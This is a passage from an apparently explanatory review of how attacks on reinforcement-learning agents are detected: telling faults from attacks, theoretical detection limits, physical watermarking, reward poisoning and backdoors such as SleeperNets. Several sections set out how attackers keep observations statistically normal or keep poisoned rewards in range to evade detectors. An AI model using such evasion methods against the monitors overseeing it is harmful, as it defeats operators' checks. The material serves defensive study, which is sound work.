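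The ratio lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the main weakness in the disturbed game is as serious in the normal game as the normal game's own main weakness, and a value near 0 means that it hardly matters there. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels with uncorrelated sensitivities. In the normal game, the average squared sensitivity is 4 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the first is the main weakness. If a disturbance makes the second pixel the main weakness, the ratio is 1/4.

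Korkmaz tried four attack methods and five natural changes: brightness and contrast, compression, rotation, a change of perspective, and blur. All the natural changes were too slight for a person to notice.

| Game | Second normal run | Attacks, lowest to highest | Natural changes, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.14–0.91 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.10–0.39 |
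| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.24–0.44 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04–0.34 | 0.08–0.49 |

The ratio usually fell when something had changed. But its ranges for attacks and natural changes overlap in all four games, so the ratio alone can't distinguish them. In Pong it also can't detect compression, which gave the same value as a second normal run.

The directions are more informative than the ratio. When Korkmaz displayed them as pictures, natural changes and attacks exposed different sets of weaknesses, and one attack method left a distinctive pattern. But the attack methods also differed from one another, so a defender would need to recognise several patterns and might miss a new one. Korkmaz suggests the method could help detect different types of attack, but did not test how often it would classify an unknown disturbance correctly. Each comparison also used states from ten episodes, which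 is slow for an alarm.

Korkmaz also cites earlier experiments in which natural changes of this kind did more damage than attacks. A slightly rotated picture, for example, can hurt an Atari agent more than a carefully computed perturbation. Harm is therefore a weaker sign of an attack than it seemed in the running and wrestling games, where random movements by an opponent rarely hurt the robots.

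### Attacks that depend on their target

Researchers who study data streams have tried to define how malicious changes differ from other changes. They typically study a classifier that sorts an endless flow of cases, such as network traffic, into legitimate and malicious. They call a change in the data "concept drift", and one that an attacker causes "adversarial concept drift".

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three characteristics of adversarial drift. It changes only the malicious cases, depends on the classifier in use, and is always meant to make that classifier fail. Two defenders using different classifiers on the same data would therefore see different attacks, but the same natural change. The attack depends on the classifier because the attacker usually begins by probing the system with test cases and observing its outputs.

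The first mark has no obvious counterpart at a junction, where no class of cars is malicious. The other two could carry over to reinforcement learning, because an attacker has to find observations that mislead a particular policy, whereas rain falls on every junction regardless of which policy controls it.

Sethi and Kantardzic point out that detectors which monitor only the data react to any change, including changes that don't affect the classifier. In earlier work they reduced such false alarms by counting the cases close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer is uncertain. For the junction agent, the equivalent might be the share of decisions in which two phases have almost the same value. A new supermarket could lengthen every queue without increasing this share. But an attacker who knows about the count can avoid the boundary, so Sethi and Kantardzic then designed a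 system specifically for adversarial drift. In their experiments it detected such drift using labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

Attackers can also exploit the drift detector. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing detectors cannot distinguish a real change from one that an attacker has faked. A fake change can make a system adapt to conditions that don't exist, or slow its adaptation to real ones. They propose a detector that learns a compressed description of the data stream and limits how much corrupted cases influence what it learns.

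Methods that limit the influence of corrupted cases assume that each case is independent of the others, which doesn't hold for an agent's transitions. They also seem unlikely to be enough against an attacker who fakes a whole new traffic pattern, since a consistent forgery has no odd cases to discount.

If attacks depend on the policy they target, engineers could test a suspicious disturbance by replacing that policy with one trained separately. Sensor noise should continue as before, but an attack fitted to the old policy should lose some of its effect. A persistent attacker would then have to find a new attack.

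Gleave and colleagues observed something like this when they retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker. The blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner. These won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so an attack made for one policy can work on another. Korkmaz cites evidence that even policies trained for different tasks share some weak directions. An attack might therefore survive a change of policy and be mistaken for a fault. A fault can also seem to disappear if the new policy copes with it better. If the attacker attacks only once, there is nothing to observe after the change.

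### When a fault hits a weak spot

A fault can look like a targeted attack by chance. Suppose 90% of attacks hit a weak spot in the policy, only 1% of faults do, and faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks. Then about ten faults hit a weak spot for every attack. A hit on a weak spot is strong evidence of an attack, because it is 90 times as likely under an attack as under a fault, but only about one in 12 of these hits comes from an attack.

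If an agent keeps learning, a fault may come to look like an attack without any coincidence. Suppose the detector in one lane fails and always reports an empty road, and the agent's reward is minus the queue lengths that the detectors report. Cars waiting in that lane no longer reduce the reward, so the agent gradually learns to give the lane less green time, and a queue grows there that the detector doesn't report. An investigator who found a single false reading, in the place where it did this policy the most harm, might reasonably suspect sabotage, when in fact the policy had adapted to the fault.

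Repetition helps to rule out chance only if the repeated cases are independent. A dead sensor that causes the same trouble on ten mornings is still one fault, but ten separate disturbances that each hit a different weak spot would be very hard to explain as faults.

Evidence from outside the agent's data may identify the cause of an alarm sooner. A technician can inspect the sensor and check the access logs for logins to the controller. Either check could give much stronger evidence of a fault or an attack than a further anomaly score would, because neither a burnt-out sensor nor a stolen password depends much on how the agent behaves.

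### Mistaking a malfunction for an attack

A wrong guess about the cause of an alarm at a junction wastes a day's work for some engineers, but the same mistake between hostile states could do far more harm. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, considers attacks on AI systems in armed forces and critical infrastructure. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned the study from RAND Europe. It covers AI in general, not just reinforcement learning.

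Researchers who analysed five scenarios concluded that miscalculation and mistrust can arise because it is hard to tell a fragile model's ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack, and hard to trace an attacker. Even a confirmed attack may not come from a rival state, since the tools are spreading to other groups. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally reach the nuclear side.

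CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a related danger. If leaders discover that someone has compromised one of their AI systems, they may doubt that other critical capabilities would survive an attack. If a conflict already seems close, this doubt could push them to escalate deliberately. A false alarm would presumably have the same effect if they believed it.

These conclusions come from scenarios and analysis, so they show how a mistake could happen but not how often. RAND recommends that governments prepare fallback options and agree on communication channels with adversaries before an incident, and that they review every significant attack on an AI system afterwards. If governments also reviewed suspected attacks that turned out to be malfunctions, they would gradually learn how common each is, and could replace the invented figure of one attack in 10,000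 with a measured one.

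## Is there a limit to what any detector can see?

Better detectors might avoid some of the misses and false alarms described so far, but statistical theory sets a limit on how well any possible detector can perform.

### The best possible test

Suppose a detector has the full record $\tau$ of an episode, meaning every observation the agent received and every action it chose. The record comes either from the distribution $P_0$ of normal episodes or from the distribution $P_1$ of attacked ones. The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable the record is under each:

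$$\Lambda(\tau) = \ln\frac{P_1(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}$$

The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. For the route agent, whose share of trips on B rose from 2% to 4% under attack, the test adds 0.69 for every trip on B and subtracts about 0.02 for every trip on A.

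The test requires exact knowledge of both distributions, which no operator has, so it serves mainly as a yardstick. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use it to study attacks on an agent's observations. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ the detection rate, every detector obeys

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{D} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-D} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$$

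The left side is the KL divergence between the detector's alarms in normal and in attacked episodes. An alarm is a yes-or-no summary of the record, and summarising data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. For a false-alarm rate of 3%, the bound gives these ceilings:

| KL divergence of the whole record (nats) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
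| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 96% |

At zero, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a detector could do equally well by ignoring the data and flagging 3% of episodes at random.

The divergence adds up over independent episodes. If an attack contributes 0.01 nats a day, it contributes 1 nat over a hundred days, and the ceiling for a detector that uses all hundred days is 69%. An attacker can therefore continue indefinitely only by leaving no trace.

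### What hiding costs the attacker

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the price of hiding with an episode of one step. The environment starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions. Its average return is 1 without an attack. These figures fit a payoff of 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state, and nothing for a wrong action:

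$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

An unrestricted attacker always shows the victim the wrong state, so the return is 0. But the victim then sees the rare state in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third. This gives 0.23 nats of evidence per episode, so about 20 episodes are enough for odds of 100 to 1.

To be undetectable, an attacker must keep the observed frequencies of the rare and common states at 1/3 and 2/3. The most harmful attack of this kind makes the rare state look common in a third of all episodes and the common state look rare in another third. In the remaining third, the victim correctly sees the common state and earns 1/2, so its average return is 1/6. The victim's observations are no different from normal, however long it watches.

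Attacks between these two extremes show the trade-off, assuming the same payoffs:

| Share of episodes in which the victim sees the rare state | Victim's return | Episodes needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (as normal) | 0.17 | No number is enough |
| 2/5 | 0.13 | About 470 |
| 1/2 | 0.08 | About 78 |
| 2/3 | 0 | About 20 |

An attack is easy to hide here because the starting state varies so much. If the rare state occurred in only 1% of episodes, a traceless attack could mislead the victim in at most 2% of episodes. In general, the environment's normal randomness hides the attack, so attacks are harder to hide in a predictable environment.

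Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, found the same trade-off when the attacker changes the agent's actions. The agent knows which action it chose and sees the next state, but not the action that the environment actually received. The evidence per step is the average KL divergence between the next states that occur under the attack and those that the chosen action would normally produce. Russo and Proutiere call this the information rate, $I$. If a detector may raise one false alarm in $T$ steps on average, its expected delay in the worst case is at least about

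$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

when $T$ is large. The cumulative-sum rule reaches this limit if its inputs are log-likelihood ratios. At the junction, one false alarm in 10,000 decisions is slightly less than one a day. An attack with an information rate of 0.1 nats would then take at least about 92 decisions to detect, or 15 minutes. At 0.01 nats it would take more than two and a half hours.

Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. One attack limited the size of each change, and the other limited the information rate. They did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect. Keeping each change small therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to detect.

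Engineers can use the same mathematics for defence. Given a model of the environment, they can estimate the lowest information rate of any attack that does a given amount of damage, and prefer a policy under which harmful attacks are easier to detect. The calculation uses an upper bound on the rate, so the real attack may be harder to detect than estimated.

A more recent experiment shows that evading a detector can make an attack much weaker. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies attacks on a model that predicts future video frames before a robot acts. When the attacker also had to evade the detector, the measured corruption of the predictions fell from 0.279 to 0.064.

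### Detection rates in four simulated tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how often a real detector caught such attacks. They used PEDM, the transition-model detector, with a cumulative sum tuned to flag 3% of clean episodes. The victims were frozen policies in four standard control tasks. Each result comes from 1,000 episodes, and each cell shows the share of episodes flagged and the victim's average return:

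| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Statistically constrained attack | Attack that matches normal statistics exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| Pole on a cart | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| Running robot | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopping robot | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

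When the conventional attacks had only a quarter of the perturbation budget, the detector still caught 76–100% of them.

The last column is consistent with the theory, since the detector flagged these attacks about as often as it flagged clean episodes. Avoiding detection weakened the attacks by widely varying amounts. The exactly matching attack did about 96% as much damage as the conventional one to the pole-balancing agent but only 16% as much to the hopping robot, although it had a larger perturbation budget.

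The constrained attacks are weaker evidence of a general limit, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted them to this detector's sensitivity, and another detector might catch them. In the running task, the attack even stopped the usual false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, the chance of no alarm in 150 clean episodes is below 1%, so an operator who tracked the number of alarms might notice the change.

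The attackers also had an exact copy of the environment's transition function. That is realistic in a simulator, but someone attacking a real junction would have to estimate how its traffic responds and would make mistakes.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could see the attacks. Ten university students watched a normal video of the pendulum and the pole-balancing task, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They marked 34% of the clean clips as suspicious and 32% of those with a constrained attack, compared with more than 80% for conventional attacks. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and an expert with longer clips might do better. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also report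 attacks that largely escape detection.

### When "normal" is a range

The bound above assumes that normal behaviour follows a single distribution. An agent that explores, learns and meets new traffic has many normal distributions of behaviour, and detecting attacks is harder when the detector must avoid false alarms under all of them.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, prove exactly when such a task is possible. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of normal distributions and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of attacked ones. For each detector, add its worst false-alarm rate over $\mathcal{P}$ to its worst miss rate over $\mathcal{Q}$. The lowest sum that any detector can approach is

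$$R = 1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mathrm{co}(\mathcal{P}),\, \mathrm{co}(\mathcal{Q})\big)$$

$\mathrm{co}$ is the convex hull, which contains all mixtures of the distributions in a set. (Infinite sets may need a technical enlargement of the hull.) The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, measured here between the closest pair of distributions from the two hulls. If the hulls touch, $R$ is 1, which a detector can achieve by guessing.

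If the route agent's normal share of trips on B can settle anywhere between 2% and 20%, the attacked share of 4% is within the normal range. A detector that observes only the choice of route then can't do better than chance in the worst case, even after a million episodes.

A mixture of normal behaviours is hardest to tell from an attack when the record is short. Suppose a healthy agent takes B in 2% of episodes on most days and in 20% on every ninth day. Its average is 4%, the same as the attacked agent's, so a detector can't tell the two apart from a single episode on an unknown day. Over many days it can, because only the healthy agent's trips on B are bunched together.

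When normal behaviour varies, an attacker can also do more damage without being detected. In the one-step example, suppose the rare state normally occurs in between a quarter and half of episodes, depending on the season. A detector that accepts this range lets the attacker raise the observed share from 1/3 to 1/2, which halves the victim's return from 1/6 to 1/12. If the normal range reached 2/3, the unrestricted attack would also go undetected.

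Larsson and colleagues' theorem covers any two sets of distributions, but applying it to learning agents is an inference. The theorem matters in practice only if the range of an agent's normal behaviour overlaps with harmful attacks, and researchers would have to measure that overlap for each system.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a related result for one kind of detector. The attacker first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then takes control of it and sends the agent false states. The agent has no transition model, only its estimated values. For each state and action, the detector averages the gap between the agent's estimate and the Q-learning target.

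With perfect values and no attack, this average tends to zero. If the estimates can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, it can be as large as $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ without an attack, so the detector has to tolerate that much. It can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough data, only if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift that the attacker's false transitions cause in any of the averages. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the shift must exceed 3.8. Halving the agent's error halves the shift that an attacker can get away with. If the attacker is active only a tenth of the time, the required shift is ten times as large. A poorly trained agent therefore gives an attacker more room than a well-trained one.

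Rani and Franceschetti prove that the training time an agent needs to detect an attacker grows in proportion to the attacker's own training time, and that no detection method can improve on this proportionality. They confirmed the proportional growth in simulations of a random walk over 11 positions, with a table of values and $\gamma = 0.4$. But their formula for the agent's training time contains the factor $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 400 times larger at $\gamma = 0.9$ than at $0.4$. They leave deep reinforcement learning and changing environments to future work.

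Poisoned models can also be hard to tell from clean ones. *When the World Lies* (2026) compares poisoned and clean world models, which are learned simulators that an agent uses for planning. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal variation between clean ones on every check, while the fourth was an obvious outlier.

A detector with a wide tolerance can still catch attacks that exceed it. *USAD* (2026) tested image detectors that raise an alarm only when the data differ from normal by more than an accepted amount. The detectors flagged fewer than 10% of batches from a harmlessly different set of photographs, but caught every batch with a conventional attack.

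The theorem describes the worst case. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) points out that a test designed for the hardest normal case can waste much of its power when the actual case is easier. Engineers can also narrow the normal range by correcting for the known exploration rate or by freezing the policy.

### Evidence the attacker does not control

All these limits depend on what the record contains. Adding another signal can't reduce the divergence between normal and attacked records, and may increase it. In the one-step example, suppose the victim also receives its real payoff through a channel that the attacker can't tamper with. A correct choice never gives a payoff of zero, but two-thirds of episodes do under the traceless attack, so the victim would discover the attack within two episodes with probability 8/9.

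Independent sensors can also help with benign shift. Suppose a camera and a buried detector both count the queue at the junction and normally differ by about one car. After a concert both count 40 cars, so the difference stays small. If an attacker hides five cars from the buried detector alone, the difference stands out, even though a queue five cars shorter would be normal on many evenings. A broken sensor would cause the same disagreement.

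Authenticated channels protect readings on their way to the controller. A sensor can sign each reading with a secret key, and the controller can reject any reading without a valid signature. This doesn't help if someone covers the sensor or steals the key. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue that authentication should therefore extend to the physical behaviour of the system. They also argue that passive monitoring can fail against intelligent attackers, and that defenders should change the system in ways that reveal these attackers.

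One way to do this is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the sensors show the expected response. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that this method targets replay attacks, which send old but genuine measurements to the controller. Ordinary detectors can miss these attacks because the measurements are statistically correct. At the junction, the controller could lengthen some green lights by a small, secret number of seconds, and a recording of last Tuesday's queues would not show the extra cars getting through.

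Suppose the sensor noise has a variance of 1 and the secret signal changes each reading by a random amount with variance $v$. The detector subtracts the response it expects. If the reading is genuine, only the noise remains, but a replayed reading contains the response to an old signal and lacks the response to the current one. The variance of what remains is then

$$1 + v + v = 1 + 2v$$

With $v = 0.25$, gathering evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 97 readings. Doubling the strength of the signal raises $v$ to 1 and reduces this to about 10 readings, but it also disturbs the system more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure for finding the best compromise, even when the controller doesn't know the system's parameters in advance.

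Engineers have begun to use the method with learned controllers. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. A policy controls the robot from camera images. A neural network predicts a compressed version of the next images from the commands, including the secret signal, and the detector compares the prediction with what arrives. A second policy, trained with reinforcement learning, sets the strength of the signal.

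Without the watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replay attacks. With it, the detector caught 29, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and in the remaining episode it raised alarms both before and during the attack. But the watermark also increased the number of clean episodes with a false alarm from none to 6 out of 30. If one episode in 10,000 contained an attack, about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

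In a separate test, an alarm also triggered a safe stop, which used the robot's joint sensors instead of its camera. The robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacked episodes without the stop, and never with it. This works only if the joint sensors can be trusted. Two of the 30 stops began before the attack.

Watermarking also depends on keeping the watermark secret. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can replace the images but can't observe the watermark. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' framework, the attacker knows every action the victim takes and can adjust the false observations to match. If that knowledge included the watermark, the false observations would contain the expected response, and the test would not detect them.

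## Can poisoned training be recognised, during learning or afterwards?

Watermarks and the detectors for trained agents assume that the training was clean. If an attacker poisoned it, the finished policy may already be compromised, and the data engineers would use as a reference may be poisoned too. Engineers can look for poisoning during training or examine the policy afterwards.

### No clean reference

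The junction agent's early records come from a poor policy and soon become outdated as a reference. Records from an earlier training run at the same junction help less than one might expect, because two runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce different policies.

Individual poisoned transitions are also hard to detect, because exploration produces odd transitions of its own. For example, if the agent gives a green light to an empty road and receives a good reward, an attacker may have edited the reward, or a platoon of cars may have arrived just as an exploratory green began.

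Suppose an agent records a million transitions and explores on 10% of its steps, and an attacker alters 500 transitions, or 0.05%. Even a detector that flagged only the exploratory and the altered transitions would be right about once in 200 alarms. Engineers could log which actions the exploration rule chose and exclude those transitions. But Schaul and colleagues found that a deep Q-network's preferred actions also keep switching without any exploration, which would still leave many odd transitions.

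### Altered rewards

The simplest kind of poisoning changes only the rewards. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who know neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment responds to actions. They limited both the number of training steps at which the attacker could alter the reward and the size of each alteration. In most of their tests on simulated control tasks, altering the rewards at a small fraction of the steps made standard algorithms learn much worse policies.

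Alterations this sparse hardly change the average reward. If the junction agent's reward has a standard deviation of 5 and an attacker changes one reward in 200 by 5 points, the average moves by 0.025. By the formula used earlier for total delay, an operator would need about 250,000 decisions to notice this change, or 29 days at one decision every ten seconds. This assumes that the rewards are independent and that their average would otherwise stay constant, which it doesn't while the agent is learning.

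The agent's learning curve needn't look unusual either. In the attacks that Xu and colleagues studied, the altered rewards follow a fixed rule, so the agent in effect learns in a consistent environment with a different goal. The rewards it receives rise as usual, and its value estimates settle. An operator who compared the rewards with a separate measure, such as travel times, would discover that the policy is bad. However, the operator would find the same mismatch if the city had chosen a poor reward, such as one that ignores a side road.

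Random errors should do less damage than a planned attack. Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with one that alters rewards at random moments, whatever the agent is doing, and found the random attack inefficient. A bug that occasionally scrambles a reward is therefore unlikely to ruin a policy. But many bugs are systematic. If the software always miscounts one lane, the error depends on the state and the action, as it does in a planned attack.

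### Backdoors and normal performance

People can notice a ruined policy because it performs badly, but an agent with a backdoor performs well until the trigger appears. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, studied an attacker who has broken into the computer that trains the agent. After an episode ends, the attacker changes a few of the stored observations and rewards before the agent learns from them.

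The researchers tested this on six tasks, including Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. The poisoned agents chose the attacker's action every time the trigger was present, and earned at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return when it was absent. The 96.5% came from a driving task in which the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, so a shortfall of 3.5 points would not stand out.

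Rathbun and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the attack can't be detected from normal performance. If the trigger never occurs naturally and the attacker knows the agent's values exactly, every policy has the same value in normal operation as it would without the attack. The best policy for the real task therefore remains the best one to learn, so the backdoor doesn't reduce the agent's normal performance.

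Poisoning can alter a very small share of the training data. Rathbun and colleagues report a share below 0.05%, with only one transition in 100,000 altered in the game Breakout and about one in 170,000 in Bitcoin trading. A random sample of 1,000 transitions from the Breakout run would have about a 1% chance of including even one altered transition. The attack paused whenever the backdoor already worked, so the later data contain the least evidence. Such small shares aren't enough for every task, and the experiments on merging onto a highway used 0.25–0.5%.

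Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning used the same bonus or penalty each time, so a defender could search for a reward that recurs suspiciously often. In the SleeperNets attack, the altered rewards depend on the agent's current estimate of its future reward. They differ from state to state and change as the agent learns, so a detection threshold that works early in training may be useless later. One weakness, which Rathbun and colleagues point out, is that the altered rewards can become very large. A defender who scans for outliers might then find them.

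These experiments used simulators, but backdoors also work on physical machines. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates one on a real wheeled robot, using a printed image as the trigger. The attacker could manipulate only part of what the robot sensed, so the remaining sensors might help expose the trigger.

### Rewards that stay within range

The same three researchers, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), followed up the remark about large rewards in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. They note that every task has a lowest and a highest possible reward. In the Atari game Q*bert, the rewards they used lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and an older attack called TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the possible range detects both attacks in their examples and never raises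 a false alarm.

Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can stop these attacks even if nobody notices them. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the attacker's preferred action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If clipping limits each reward to at most 1, a bonus can raise the value of the second action only to 1.

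The range check stops only attacks that need extreme rewards. Rathbun and colleagues designed another attack that keeps every reward within its natural range and also changes some of the recorded actions. The agent then credits the attacker's action with good results that a different action produced. This attack succeeded every time in several tasks and hardly affected normal performance. The range check is still worth having because it takes almost no effort, but data that pass it may still be poisoned.

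The newer attack leaves a trace because the stored action differs from the one the agent took. At the junction, the record might show a green light for the east–west road while the north–south queue gets shorter. A transition model could flag this as unlikely. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 clean transitions in every million, far more than the few hundred an attacker might have altered.

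An exact comparison would work better. The signal hardware could keep its own log of the commands it received, and engineers could check every stored action against that log. This would reveal every changed action unless the attacker could edit both records. A programming error that pairs each state with the previous action would also produce mismatches, but in nearly all transitions rather than a chosen few. SleeperNets recommends isolated training systems, which would make these records harder for an attacker to reach.

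### Detectors borrowed from image classification

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of transitions that someone else recorded. Anyone who can edit and share such a data set can poison it. Because the data don't change during training, detectors from image classification should have their best chance of working here.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the data in four datasets, three for simulated robots and one for driving, and trained agents on each with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, the agents performed only 3.4% worse on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, their returns fell by 47–65%, depending on the task.

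Gong and colleagues then tried two detectors that look for poisoned examples in a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Activation clustering takes the activations from the second-to-last layer, compresses those for each example to three numbers, and sorts the examples into two groups. If one group is much smaller, the detector labels that group as poisoned. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the examples furthest out along it.

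| Robot | Activation clustering: precision | Activation clustering: recall | Spectral signatures: precision | Spectral signatures: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 10.4% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| Running | 5.1% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Walking | 18.7% | 35.9% | 19.0% | 30.5% |

Precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall are measured here per example, not per episode. If a tenth of the tested examples were poisoned, as in the data sets, flagging examples at random would give a precision of about 10%, so both detectors did no better than guessing for the hopping robot and worse than guessing for the running one. Gong and colleagues also gave spectral signatures information that a real defender wouldn't have, by setting the number of examples to flag at 1.2 times the number of poisoned ones.

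In the driving task, activation clustering averaged 39.4% precision and 49.5% recall across the nine learning algorithms. With one algorithm it found every poisoned example without a false alarm, but with three others it found none, although the poisoned data were meant to plant the same backdoor in each case. With the algorithm that allowed perfect detection in the driving task, it detected nothing for the running robot, so a defender couldn't just choose the algorithm that makes poison easiest to find. Gong and colleagues suggest that detection was better in the driving task because the trigger was a white patch that differed sharply from its surroundings.

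Activation clustering probably gave poor results for the robots because their data have no class labels. On images, defenders normally apply it to one label at a time. If an attacker has labelled some pictures of dogs as cats, the activations for the dogs tend to form their own group within the cat label. A robot's activations may also form groups for harmless reasons, for example because the robot is sometimes in the air and sometimes on the ground.

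A third detector, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. It identified two of the 36 poisoned agents. Gong and colleagues attribute this low detection rate to the kind of backdoor they used, which makes the agent perform badly without tying the trigger to one action.

Further training on clean data didn't reliably remove the backdoor either. After extra training equal to a tenth of the original, the agents' performance with the trigger present improved by 8.1% in the best task and got slightly worse in another.

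### Inspecting the network's activations

Someone who buys or downloads a policy may never see its training data. Even clean training data wouldn't prove the policy is safe, because attackers can also add a backdoor after training or through a software component (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*). The defender then has to examine the finished policy, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like.

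Ordinary performance tests are of little use for detecting a backdoor. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained one clean and one backdoored agent to cross a small grid with a river of lava. The backdoor's trigger was a cross made of ordinary lava squares, so it used only elements already in the game. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time.

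Triggers of this kind can also defeat defences that clean up the observation. In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues tested a method that removes whatever doesn't fit the patterns in clean pictures. It removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not a missing brick, which looks like a normal part of the game.

Their own detector uses the policy network's activations. They recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and set lower and upper limits for each, for example the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its values. The detector raises an alarm when too many activations fall outside their limits. The best version caught 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and flagged 3% of those without it.

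To use this method, a defender needs the network's weights and a clean environment in which to run the network. The results come from one trigger in one small grid, and they somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a defender. Vyas and colleagues tested nine pairs of limits with 80 alarm thresholds each, and used episodes with the trigger to find the best of these 720 combinations. A defender who has never seen the trigger would have to choose the settings from clean data alone.

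A harmless but unfamiliar situation could also push activations outside their limits. The researchers made one useful check by comparing activations when the agent saw the trigger with those when it saw the goal, which is also important to it, and found a significant difference. They didn't test how the network would respond to a new layout or a faulty sensor.

### Drift in the agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. For each of the $K$ actions, the defender records the average probability $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs. At each later step, the detector works out how many standard deviations the current probability $p_k$ lies from its average, and calls this distance $z_k$. The drift score for the step is half the sum of the squared distances:

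$$z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k \qquad\qquad \text{drift score} = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

A tiny constant added to each $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent has two actions with average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is 0.25 if the probabilities at one step are 0.75 and 0.25, and 4 if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

The detector summarises a whole run with two numbers: the average score and the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It measures how many standard deviations each number is from its average in clean runs and adds the results. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 would raise an alarm. The detector's AUROC was above 0.90 in four Atari games.

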